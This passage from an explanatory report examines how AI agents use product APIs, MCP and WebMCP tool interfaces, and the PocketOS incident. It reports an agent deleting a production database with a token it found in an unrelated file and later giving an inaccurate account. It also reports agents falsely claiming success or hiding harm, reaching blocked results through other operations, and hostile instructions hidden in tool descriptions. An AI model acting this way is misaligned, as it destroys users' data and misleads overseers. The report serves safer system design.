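As in the 440-task test, the check covered only the changes that mattered to each goal. An agent that has to send Immich's whole configuration to change one setting could therefore alter another setting by mistake and still pass.

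### Endpoint names without instructions

To see how much documentation mattered, Peng repeated the 58 tasks with a reduced reference that gave only the request type and path of each endpoint, with no input names, examples or explanations. The agent completed 50 tasks, six fewer than before, and again failed every task it had failed the first time.

Four of the six were operations on equipment records in Snipe-IT, where the path doesn't show what the request must include. According to Snipe-IT's */hardware/:id/checkout* page, a request to hand out a laptop must include a numeric status ID and a field called `checkout_to_type`, which specifies whether the recipient is a person, a place or another piece of equipment. It must also identify that recipient in a matching field, such as `assigned_user`. An agent can guess that the `id` in the path means the laptop, but it has little chance of guessing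 the other required fields and values.

The other two failures were uploading a photo to Immich and creating a rule in Firefly III, a personal finance program. Simple requests, such as creating a named item in Gitea, still worked because they follow common conventions. *SilentProbe* (2026) reports errors in all 88 cases where the documentation listed only some of an input's permitted values, compared with 9 of 178 where it listed them all.

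### Where the p-value comes from

Peng tested the drop from 56 to 50 with McNemar's exact test, which is designed for paired results such as the same task under two conditions. He reports p = 0.031, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur about 3.1% of the time if the documentation made no difference.

The test excludes the 52 tasks whose outcome stayed the same, 50 successes and 2 failures, because they don't favour either reference. If documentation made no difference, each of the six changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of six losses would then be (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Six gains would have been equally extreme, so the test doubles the figure to 2/64, which is 0.03125.

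Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that this exact test is overly cautious. For small samples they prefer a version that subtracts the probability of the observed result, which gives 1/64 here, or about 0.016. But the exact result depends on all six tasks. With five losses and no gains, p would be 2/32, or 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

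A bigger problem is that four of the changes happened in one product, Snipe-IT. The test treats them as independent, but one awkward feature of Snipe-IT's API could have caused all four. Counting each affected product once leaves three changes, all in the same direction, and p rises to 2/8, or 0.25. The kind of operation that failed is better evidence, because the agent struggled where the server required fields that nobody could infer from the path.

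Peng ran this comparison with only one model, and models use documentation differently. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) reports that for 12 of 17 documentation fields, removing the field had opposite effects on different models.

### When the agent has to find the endpoints too

Even the reduced reference told the agent which endpoints existed. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave agents only a service's name, its base address and general instructions. Nine models had to carry out 224 tasks on working copies of the APIs of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project manager Linear.

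The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, scored 88.1 out of 100 without any documentation. Partly completed tasks earned some credit, but a task with any unexpected change to the data earned no points. Relevant documentation raised the nine models' average pass rate by 7.0 percentage points, but their average score rose by only 2.4 points, a gain that wasn't statistically reliable.

Documentation helped most with new operations. Box released a set of endpoints for organising files into "hubs" in July 2025, after most of the models had finished training. Documentation added an average of 19.0 points on hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 31.9 points on hub tasks and nothing on the others.

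In one hub task without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older Box feature called collections, got empty replies and then falsely reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it created the hub and added the files.

These results help resolve the disagreement over whether documentation widens an agent's reach. Documentation adds little for an established API that a model probably learned about in training, so a company can't protect such an API by taking its documentation down. For new or unusual operations, documentation can determine whether an agent succeeds. Peng may have underestimated that effect, because the ten products he studied are open source and his agent may have seen their documentation during training.

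### The tasks with no endpoint

Peng also gave the agents 19 tasks that had no official API, and none of the three models completed any of them. He had limited the agents to official APIs and told them to report that they couldn't do a task when no documented endpoint fitted, so the result doesn't show that keeping an operation off the API stops agents. He acknowledges that the result follows from the design, and uses it to check that he had classified the tasks correctly and that the agents couldn't pass a task by inventing a success.

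In ordinary use, an agent might also have a browser. The hybrid agent that deleted the shop reviews had no suitable API operation either, and it opened the page instead. The 0 of 19 result doesn't show how an agent would behave with a browser, or without the instruction to give up.

There had originally been a twentieth task of this kind. Peng removed it after the experiment because an agent had succeeded.

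### Restoring a page without a restore endpoint

The task was to return a BookStack page to an earlier version. BookStack's interface lists a page's past versions. UCLA's *Page Revisions*, a public example of such a list, says users can compare and restore versions "if permissions allow". The API had no endpoint for restoring a version, so the agent put the original content back with the ordinary page-editing operation.

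Peng excluded the task because it no longer tested what happens without an API. He also treats it as a safety finding, because the agent produced a result that the designers had made available only on the screen. A vendor that wants to prevent a result therefore has to consider every combination of operations that could produce it, not just the endpoint named for it.

This case was probably harmless. Anyone who can edit a page can usually retype its old text, and in Confluence, a similar product, the restore endpoint requires only permission to update the content, according to Atlassian's *Content versions*. The agent also had administrator rights. BookStack's *Getting Started* explains that the permissions of the user's account limit what a program can do through the API, so an agent with a read-only account should not have been able to restore the page this way.

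The example would matter more if the restore button had extra protection. Suppose a company required a manager's approval to restore an old price list but let any employee edit the page. An agent with editing rights could put the old prices back by editing the page, without needing approval.

Some developers want agents to be able to combine operations in unplanned ways. Shipper and Claude list this ability among the benefits of giving agents small, general tools. Every's *How to Build Agent-native* (2026) describes a reading app that can identify a book from a scanned page and describe its characters without spoilers, although nobody programmed it to do so.

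### Looking for the specification

The second safety observation is that some agents requested `/docs.json`, the product's own OpenAPI specification, to look for more endpoints. They did this in failed attempts at features that the supplied reference didn't cover, though Peng doesn't say how often. Checking the official specification is a sensible way to find out whether a documented endpoint exists, so this wasn't necessarily disobedience.

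A company can't limit an agent by giving it a short reference if the server publishes the full specification. If the invoicing firm leaves the section on deletion out of its agent's reference, the agent can still read about deletion in the specification.

Peng's warning that the screen is not a safe boundary rests on these two observations. They support the warning for agents with administrator rights but don't show what an agent could reach using a token with narrow permissions.

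### The untested part of the scale

The experiment tested accessibility and discoverability but not controllability. Peng scored the controls from documentation and did not compare agents with and without them. He leaves the effect of controls on agents' behaviour to later research.

Narrow scopes will probably work if the server checks them correctly. Risk labels are less certain to work, because a model may overlook a label or treat the user's request as justifying the risk. Confirmation depends on the person confirming. Shipper and Claude suggest requiring explicit approval when an agent takes an important, hard-to-reverse action on its own initiative, but they say this needs validation. They also treat a direct request from the user as approval, which would not help if the bookkeeper asked the agent to "clear out old customers" without realising that the bakery was among them.

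Peng recommends adding controls to operations that agents can already call, since this doesn't require new APIs. For the 490 capabilities with at most scoped authentication, adding a risk label would be the easiest way to raise the score. But a trash folder would be more useful to the bookkeeper, because she could restore the bakery even if the agent had ignored every warning.

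## Interfaces written for agents: the Model Context Protocol and WebMCP

Programmers read the documentation of an ordinary API once and then write code that calls it. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Peng's audit counted as an official route into a product, the model reads the documentation while it works and chooses what to call. The wording of the documentation therefore affects what an agent does, and someone can try to misuse the agent through it.

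### Host, client and server

Anthropic introduced MCP so that developers would not have to write a separate connection between each AI application and each service. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that an application using ten services previously needed ten custom integrations, and a second application using the same services needed ten more. With MCP, any application that supports the standard can use any service that also supports it.

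MCP defines three roles. The host is the AI application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The server is a program that offers a service's operations as "tools", and the invoicing company could write one for its API. The client is a component of the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to the invoicing server and a calendar server runs two clients.

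The model can reach the server only through the client. It outputs a tool's name and inputs, and the client sends the request, which gives the host a chance to stop the call.

### What the model reads about a tool

The current version of the specification has its release date as its name, 2026-07-28. A client that follows it sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back a list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out in a standard format what inputs the tool accepts and which of them it requires. The invoicing company's server might return this entry:

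```json
{
  "name": "delete_customer",
  "description": "Permanently deletes a customer. To hide a customer instead, use archive_customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The host adds this entry to the text that the model receives with the user's request. An OpenAPI file would contain much of the same information, plus the endpoint's address. The MCP entry needs no address because the server's code turns the tool call into `DELETE /v1/customers/4182`.

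A server may leave out tools that the caller's token doesn't permit. An agent with a read-only token would then never see `delete_customer`. It could still guess the name, so the server also has to check the token when a call arrives.

### Deleting the bakery through MCP

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to delete the bakery. The model chooses `delete_customer` and fills in the number. The client then sends a request whose main part looks like this:

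```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_customer",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": 4182 }
  }
}
```

The server checks the input and the token, calls the company's API and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. If the call fails because of an error the model might be able to fix, such as a wrong customer number, the result includes an explanation so that the model can try again. The explanation is useful when the input was mistyped, but less useful when the API refused the request. For example, an agent that learns it can't delete the bakery's record because of unpaid invoices might cancel the invoices and repeat the deletion.

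The July version also changed how a server requests input in the middle of a call. The server now responds with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), a manager at the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. The invoicing server could use it to point out the unpaid invoices. Unlike a dialog in a web page, the question reaches every agent that uses the tool, but the server relies on the host to show it to a person.

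The specification separates strict requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. A host that deleted the bakery without asking anyone would go against the recommendation but could still conform to the standard.

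Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol opened each connection with a handshake and gave it a session number. The July version drops both, mainly so that any of a company's machines can answer any request. A server that needs to connect one call to the next now issues an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model sends back in later calls. The specification calls this identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's permission each time they receive it.

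Requests sent over the web must now also carry the tool's name in a header, the part of a web request that routing equipment reads first. A firm could therefore block every call to `delete_customer` at the edge of its network, even when an agent's token permits the call.

### Whose agent is calling

For remote servers, MCP's authorization follows the OAuth standard. The host sends the bookkeeper to the login page of an authorization server, the program that issues tokens for the invoicing company. She logs in and approves the access. The authorization server returns a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token.

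A host may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to obtain a code that another issued. Under the July version, clients must check who issued a response before redeeming the code, and they may not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. These changes make access harder to steal, but the company that issues a token still decides how much it permits.

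Many early servers identified themselves with an API key, a secret string that someone copies into the server's settings, which is simpler than using OAuth. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, examined 116 servers from the official catalogue of July 2025. In 87 of them, every tool called the company's ordinary web API. Of those 87, 48.3% used an API key and only 10.3% used OAuth.

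About half of the 87 servers could run only as local programs, which the host starts on the user's computer. The key is then likely to be on the same computer as the agent. If the agent can open files there, it may find the key and call the API directly, bypassing any limits in the MCP server.

### Read-only and destructive labels

A server can attach four labels to a tool. The specification calls them annotations, and each one answers a yes-or-no question.

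| Label | Question | If missing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | Distrust what comes back if yes |

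All four labels are advisory. The server's author sets them, and the protocol doesn't make a tool behave as its labels describe. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that a server could mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

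Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. Labels can help prevent honest mistakes. If the invoicing company correctly marks `delete_customer` as destructive, the host can warn the bookkeeper before the model deletes a customer through a misunderstanding. Labels offer no protection if their author is dishonest or the host ignores them.

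A label also describes the tool rather than a particular call, so an `update_customer` tool would have the same labels whether the agent corrected one address or blanked out every field.

Under the cautious defaults, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. But many servers don't label their tools, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can touch), while large companies want more labels. At the time, no client showed the labels in its approval prompts.

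Peng's audit gave a product more points for controllability for having labels like these than for having scoped tokens. MCP's maintainers, however, advise developers to enforce any guarantee that has to hold through authorization, network controls or a sandbox, and to use labels mainly to inform people. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is now considering six proposals to change the labels, according to MCP's description of the group.

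### Which operations companies offer

Most MCP servers add little to the API behind them. Mastouri and colleagues found that 80 of the 87 servers built entirely on web APIs passed calls through without combining operations or adding controls such as rate limits. However, companies were selective about which operations they passed through. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, but its MCP server had 51 tools.

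The researchers compared 42 servers with the companies' OpenAPI files, which listed 6,966 operations in all. The median server offered 19% of its company's operations, and the median for the largest APIs was 6%.

| Kind of operation | Operations in the APIs | Share offered through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 186 | 72.6% |
| Reading data | 3,418 | 19.4% |
| Changing data | 2,679 | 10.9% |
| Destructive | 867 | 6.6% |
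| Roles and permissions | 209 | 5.7% |
| Settings | 117 | 2.6% |

An agent that relies on an MCP server is thus much less likely to find a delete operation than one that reads the API's full documentation. Mastouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as deliberate selection. But they studied code and did not interview developers, so companies may instead have started with the operations customers asked for most, as Peng suggested for gaps in APIs. In that case, a company could add a missing operation as soon as a customer asks for it.

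Of the 87 servers, 73.6% had no setting for turning individual tools off. A firm that wanted its agent to have only some of the tools on one of these servers had to either obtain a token with narrower permissions or find a host that could filter the tools.

### Turning an OpenAPI file into an MCP server

A company can also generate its server automatically. Mastouri and colleagues built a converter that makes one tool from each operation in an OpenAPI file and ran it on 77 APIs. Of the 2,190 tools they tried, 76% worked. Most failures came from errors that affected a whole file, such as a missing description of how to log in. All 81 GitHub tools and all 151 Stripe tools in the sample failed for this reason. After a second program compared the files with the companies' documentation and repaired them, all the GitHub and Stripe tools worked and the overall rate rose to 94.2%.

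The researchers told the model, Claude, which tool to call and what inputs to use. The 94.2% therefore measures whether the tools worked, and an agent that had to choose among hundreds of tools would probably do worse. Mastouri and colleagues cite research in which performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew.

Automatic conversion also skips developers' manual choice of which operations to expose. Converting GitHub's OpenAPI file would produce 1,114 tools, including every destructive operation in the file. The researchers filtered out the kinds of operations that companies usually omit and merged some pairs of read operations. This cut the median number of tools per API from 73 to 49, still far above the official servers' median of 18.

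The filter removes an operation only if all of its categories are on the exclusion list. Deleting an invoice belongs to the destructive category, which is on the list, but also to a category for billing and invoices, which is not, so the filter would keep the tool for deleting invoices. A company that converts its API this way should still check the result for operations it doesn't want agents to have.

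### How good the descriptions are

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Three language models from different companies scored each description from 1 to 5 on six aspects. An average score below 3 on any aspect counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor design.

| Flaw | Share of tools |
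|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Inputs poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or unhelpful | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

At least one flaw appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions, but the standard was demanding, and a description could fail just for lacking an example. An Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for its purpose and counted as flawed. The 56% with an unclear purpose are more worrying, because they may lead a model to choose the wrong tool.

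Tool descriptions on official servers were no better than those on servers written by volunteers. PayPal's invoice tool was described only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." An agent reading this can't tell whether the tool also sends the invoice to the customer. The most common flaw, a missing statement of limitations, also matters for safety, because that statement is the natural place to warn that a deletion is permanent.

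Vague wording can also lead an agent to fetch more data than it needs. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a share-price tool whose description mentioned a start and an end but did not name the inputs or the date format. The model downloaded several years of data to answer a question about one month. If the tool returned customer records, the same mistake would expose personal data that the task did not require.

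### What better descriptions changed

To find out whether the flaws mattered, the researchers had a model rewrite the descriptions and tested four models on 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. The share of tasks completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. Results improved in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and area and got worse in 4. The median number of steps rose by about 67%.

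For three of the models, the comparison figures came from an earlier paper by another team. The researchers tested only Qwen3-Next, a fairly small model, with both sets of descriptions themselves. With the better descriptions, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, a statistically significant gain, and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. The evidence that better descriptions help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make agents slower.

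Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version of the rewritten descriptions, with only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. In another test, leaving out the examples did no measurable harm. A few clear sentences about what a tool does, when to use it and where it fails may be enough.

These models completed fewer than a third of the tasks even with better descriptions, and current models may need less help. The benchmark measured only whether agents achieved their goals. No similar test has shown that clearer descriptions prevent unwanted deletions, though they plausibly do.

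### Descriptions as instructions

Hasan and colleagues point out that a tool description is both a specification and a prompt. Rewriting one can therefore improve an agent's work, but a server's developer can also hide an instruction in it that the model may follow. A programmer can ignore a strange instruction in an API's documentation, but a model receives the description as text alongside the user's request, and current models cannot reliably distinguish text that has the authority to direct them from text that does not.

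The user doesn't have to call the hostile tool for this to happen, because the host typically gives the model the descriptions of all available tools at the start. An MCP server can also change its list of tools over time. A description that was harmless when the firm approved the server may be harmful a month later, and the firm may not notice unless the host compares the old and new versions.

Experiments have already shown a milder form of influence. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues edited the descriptions of competing tools, and some edits drastically increased how often models chose a tool. A payment company could use this to win business from agents without improving its service. The experiments measured which tool a model preferred, so they don't show how often a model would obey a harmful instruction.

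The danger grows when an agent has tools from several servers. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. The invoicing tools would give an agent the first, and an email tool could give it the other two. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this general kind using a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. As described in the Model Context Protocol's March post, the risk depends on the whole session rather than any one server, so a company can't remove it by checking its own tools.

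Labels don't prevent this attack, because they don't make a model resist hostile instructions, and whoever wrote the hostile description would also have written the labels. A host could do more by requiring approval for any action that sends data out after the agent has read content from a stranger. The invoicing company can limit the damage by issuing narrow tokens. An agent with a read-only token can't delete the bakery's record, even if it follows a hostile description from another server.

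According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator, the security company OX Security published a disclosure in April and May 2026 alleging a design flaw in how Anthropic's official MCP development kits execute commands when a host launches a local server. A model that better resisted malicious text would not fix this, because the danger would come from a program running on the user's computer. The announcement of the July version describes several changes to authorization but none to how hosts launch local servers.

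### Tools inside a web page

WebMCP applies the same idea to web pages. The page's own code, rather than a separate server, declares tools that an agent in the browser can call. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* defines it as an interface through which web applications provide tools written in JavaScript. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reports that a developer can also turn an existing form into a tool.

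In the invoicing program, the bookkeeper would log in as usual and open the customer list, where the page would provide her agent with a `delete_customer` tool. When the agent called it, a function in the page would run with customer number 4182 and send the deletion request with her cookie, so the agent wouldn't need its own token. It also wouldn't have to find a button in a screenshot.

The agent still acts with all of the bookkeeper's permissions, as it would by clicking, but the company gains its own function between the agent and the operation. That function can refuse to delete customers with unpaid invoices, open a dialog for the bookkeeper or leave deletion out altogether. It could also mark the request as coming from a tool call, so the company's log would no longer show the deletion as the bookkeeper's own.

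WebMCP works only while the page is open in a browser tab or an app's built-in browser view. Google doesn't support it in browsers that run without a visible window, according to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*. This makes it more likely that a person is nearby, but not that they are watching.

### WebMCP's status

WebMCP is still experimental. Google announced in May 2026 that Chrome 149 would include it as an origin trial, which lets websites turn on an unfinished feature for their ordinary visitors. Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* schedules the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimates that WebMCP will ship on desktop and Android in version 157.

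A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, publishes the WebMCP draft. The draft is not a W3C standard and is not on the track to become one. In the summer of 2026, the group asked for reviews of the draft's architecture, privacy and security. According to the minutes of the group's 20 August meeting (W3C, 2026), the architecture reviewers had not yet responded, and their entry for the proposal listed "multi-stakeholder support" as missing. The draft's editors come from Microsoft and Google, whose browsers use the same engine.

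WebMCP poses a difficult trust problem for the reviewers because any page the agent opens could supply tool descriptions. An agent comparing prices at ten unfamiliar shops might read ten sets of descriptions from people nobody at the firm has checked. With MCP, a user has to install or connect a server, which at least gives the firm a chance to decide whether to trust it.

Adopting WebMCP also gives a company less control than it may expect, because the site's buttons and internal endpoint remain available. If the `delete_customer` function rejects an agent's request, the agent can use either of them instead, unless the company's server makes the same check.

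## PocketOS: a production database deleted through a documented API

Railway hosts software and databases for other businesses, and it runs an MCP server through which agents can manage its customers' projects. In April 2026, a coding agent instead called Railway's ordinary API with a token it had found in a file, and deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day, is the fullest account.

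### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Software companies usually test changes in a staging copy of their system, separate from the production copy that customers use. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging on the afternoon of Friday 24 April. It was the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It came across a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or token was not the one a service expected, and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage where a program on Railway keeps its data.

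To delete anything, the agent needed a token. It searched the company's files and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway this instruction:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request used GraphQL, in which all requests go to a single address and the text of each request specifies the operation. This one contained the operation and the volume's ID, but nothing to show whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

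The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

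### Which details have independent support

Railway later published its own account, which confirms the technical core of the story.

| Detail | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent used a token from the user's computer to delete a production volume | Crane and Railway |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Crane and Railway |
| The API deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it | Crane and Railway |
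| The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch | Crane |
| The token was in an unrelated file and was meant for domains | Crane |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane |
| The agent thought it was deleting only staging data | The agent, when asked afterwards |

Both heise online's *AI agent deletes data* and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) retell Crane's post and add little to it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* uses "reportedly" for both the deletion and the model involved.

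The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a model writes such an explanation after the event, and a plausible explanation may not match what produced the action. Part of the answer is overstated, because the safety rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

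This caution is supported by 2026 tests in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, for which Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran five current models in them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. If the account from Crane's agent was inaccurate, it overstated the agent's fault rather than hiding it. An angry user's demand for an explanation can push a model toward sounding contrite as much as toward being accurate.

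The guess is plausible. According to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a volume can have a separate instance in each environment, such as staging or production, but the delete operation applies to the volume. A caller who meant to delete only the staging instance could easily delete more. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's makes clear whether staging and production shared this volume.

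### What Railway recovered

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April, three days after the deletion, in which he said Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery.

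Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy of the data Railway restored. He writes that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. He also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane was wrong to conclude that no recent copy had survived, but he couldn't have known this at the time.

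Another customer had less luck. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) posted *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's support forum after deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call. The volume contained production data, and the customer asked for any snapshot from before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and didn't mention disaster backups. Customers can't rely on a recovery that may depend on how much attention their case gets.

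The customer in the earlier loss described the deletion as their own mistake, which also shows that the API call was dangerous even without an AI agent deciding to make it.

### Limiting what the token can do

A token that permitted only changes to domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway had no such tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the differences obvious.

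The two men are talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. PocketOS presumably needed to change domains in production, and if so, even a token limited to that environment could have deleted the production volume. In that case, only a limit on operations would have helped. Railway offered such finer permissions through OAuth, for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

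Other hosting companies require a permission specific to deleting volumes, or one limited to actions on volumes. Northflank's *Delete volume* lists a permission of the first kind. Akamai's *Delete a volume* requires a scope for reading and writing volumes, which would have stopped a token meant for domains from deleting a volume, but not a token meant for resizing volumes.

Narrow tokens make ordinary automation harder to run. A company needs more of them, has to replace each one when it expires, and finds out that a permission is missing when a job fails, so a single token that can do everything is tempting. But narrower access may not reduce completed work by much. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 tasks with checks such as scoped credentials, lists of allowed actions and spending caps in place, and 94 of 234 with no defence. The two groups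 contain different incidents, so the figures show only that such checks needn't stop most work.

With these checks in place, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions across all five models. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. The weak checks were those that matched the form of an action. For example, one blocked filling in a saved password on an unapproved site but did not block a button that reused a saved login.

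A scope also works only if every system that receives the credential enforces it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into Railway's systems in October 2026 and stole a credential intended only for building customers' software. An internal scheduling system accepted the credential anyway, and the attacker used it to read data from other builds. Railway later cancelled every user's sessions and tokens.

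### Keeping production credentials away from the agent

PocketOS could also have kept any credentials that worked in production off the computer where the agent worked. The agent did not receive the domain token as part of its task, but one of the files it could access contained the token, so the agent could do anything the token allowed. Giving the agent its own carefully limited token would not have changed this.

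*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of AI-related losses for insurers, likewise notes that PocketOS had reportedly given the agent instructions, but that no technical control enforced the boundary around production.

One simulation by Wang and colleagues shows how well such a boundary can protect data. It reproduces a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the simulation, the agent had to fix a bug in a program whose tests used the live database, so running the tests erased it. Current models erased the database in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live data remained intact in all 15 sessions.

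Keeping production separate from other environments is expensive and inconvenient. A company has to maintain a second database that resembles the first, and developers still need some access to production to investigate faults that appear only there. They are then likely to leave a working credential on their own computers because they will need it again.

### Asking a person first

The deletion needed no confirmation. Crane wants providers to require one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. He also suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed, but that would not stop an agent that can read the name. Railway's command-line tool normally asks for confirmation, but scripts and agents can both skip the question with the `--yes` option.

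A real confirmation needs a person to answer it. Many companies have programs that test and release new code automatically, creating temporary databases and deleting them minutes later. If each deletion needed confirmation, those programs would stop until someone answered.

Even people who are present may get tired of approving an agent's actions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who turned off their coding agents' approval requests because the requests interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. According to the paper, two of the agents later deleted production tables. The company lost nothing because the tables were temporary and the developer had meant to rebuild them.

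In simulations by Wang and colleagues, no harm occurred in the 135 sessions where agents had to ask for confirmation. However, the simulated user was a program that approved only what the task had asked for, whereas a real user might click "yes" out of habit. Task completion with confirmation varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 21 of 27 tasks, while GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence.

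### Waiting 48 hours before deleting

Railway had already solved this problem on the screen. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explained what happened when someone deleted a volume through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects:

1. The server checked that the person was an administrator and, if the account used two-factor authentication, asked for the second factor.
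2. It marked the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away and emailed the administrators.
3. It waited for either a cancellation or the deadline.
4. If nobody cancelled, it destroyed the data.

The API skipped the wait, and the employee who answered the customer on 13 April wrote that it "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." Unlike the invoicing program's dialog, this protection was on the server, but Railway had applied it to only one of the two routes.

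Delaying the PocketOS deletion would probably have limited the damage to a short outage. Crane noticed almost at once and would have had until Sunday afternoon to cancel. Unlike confirmation, a delay can help even if nobody foresees the mistake. Someone still has to notice it in time, so a delay would do less to protect a volume that nobody opens for a month.

The delay can also mislead automated programs, because the API confirms a deletion while the volume still exists. In August 2026, after Railway had extended the delay to its API, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API kept confirming a deletion while the volume remained in the list. The user tried again several times before learning that the volume was in its 48-hour window. An agent could likewise conclude that the ordinary deletion hadn't worked and try something more drastic. A reply such as "scheduled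 for deletion in 48 hours" would prevent this.

The window can also be too long. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another user asked for an immediate deletion, and Railway replied that even its staff couldn't shorten the wait. That prevents an agent from getting an exception by asking, but it would be a problem for a company that had to erase someone's personal data immediately.

Restoring a deleted volume is a separate operation that people have to know about. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a user who had accidentally deleted a test database reattached its volume to a running program. The volume was still due for deletion, and the user still couldn't read the data.

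### Keeping backups somewhere else

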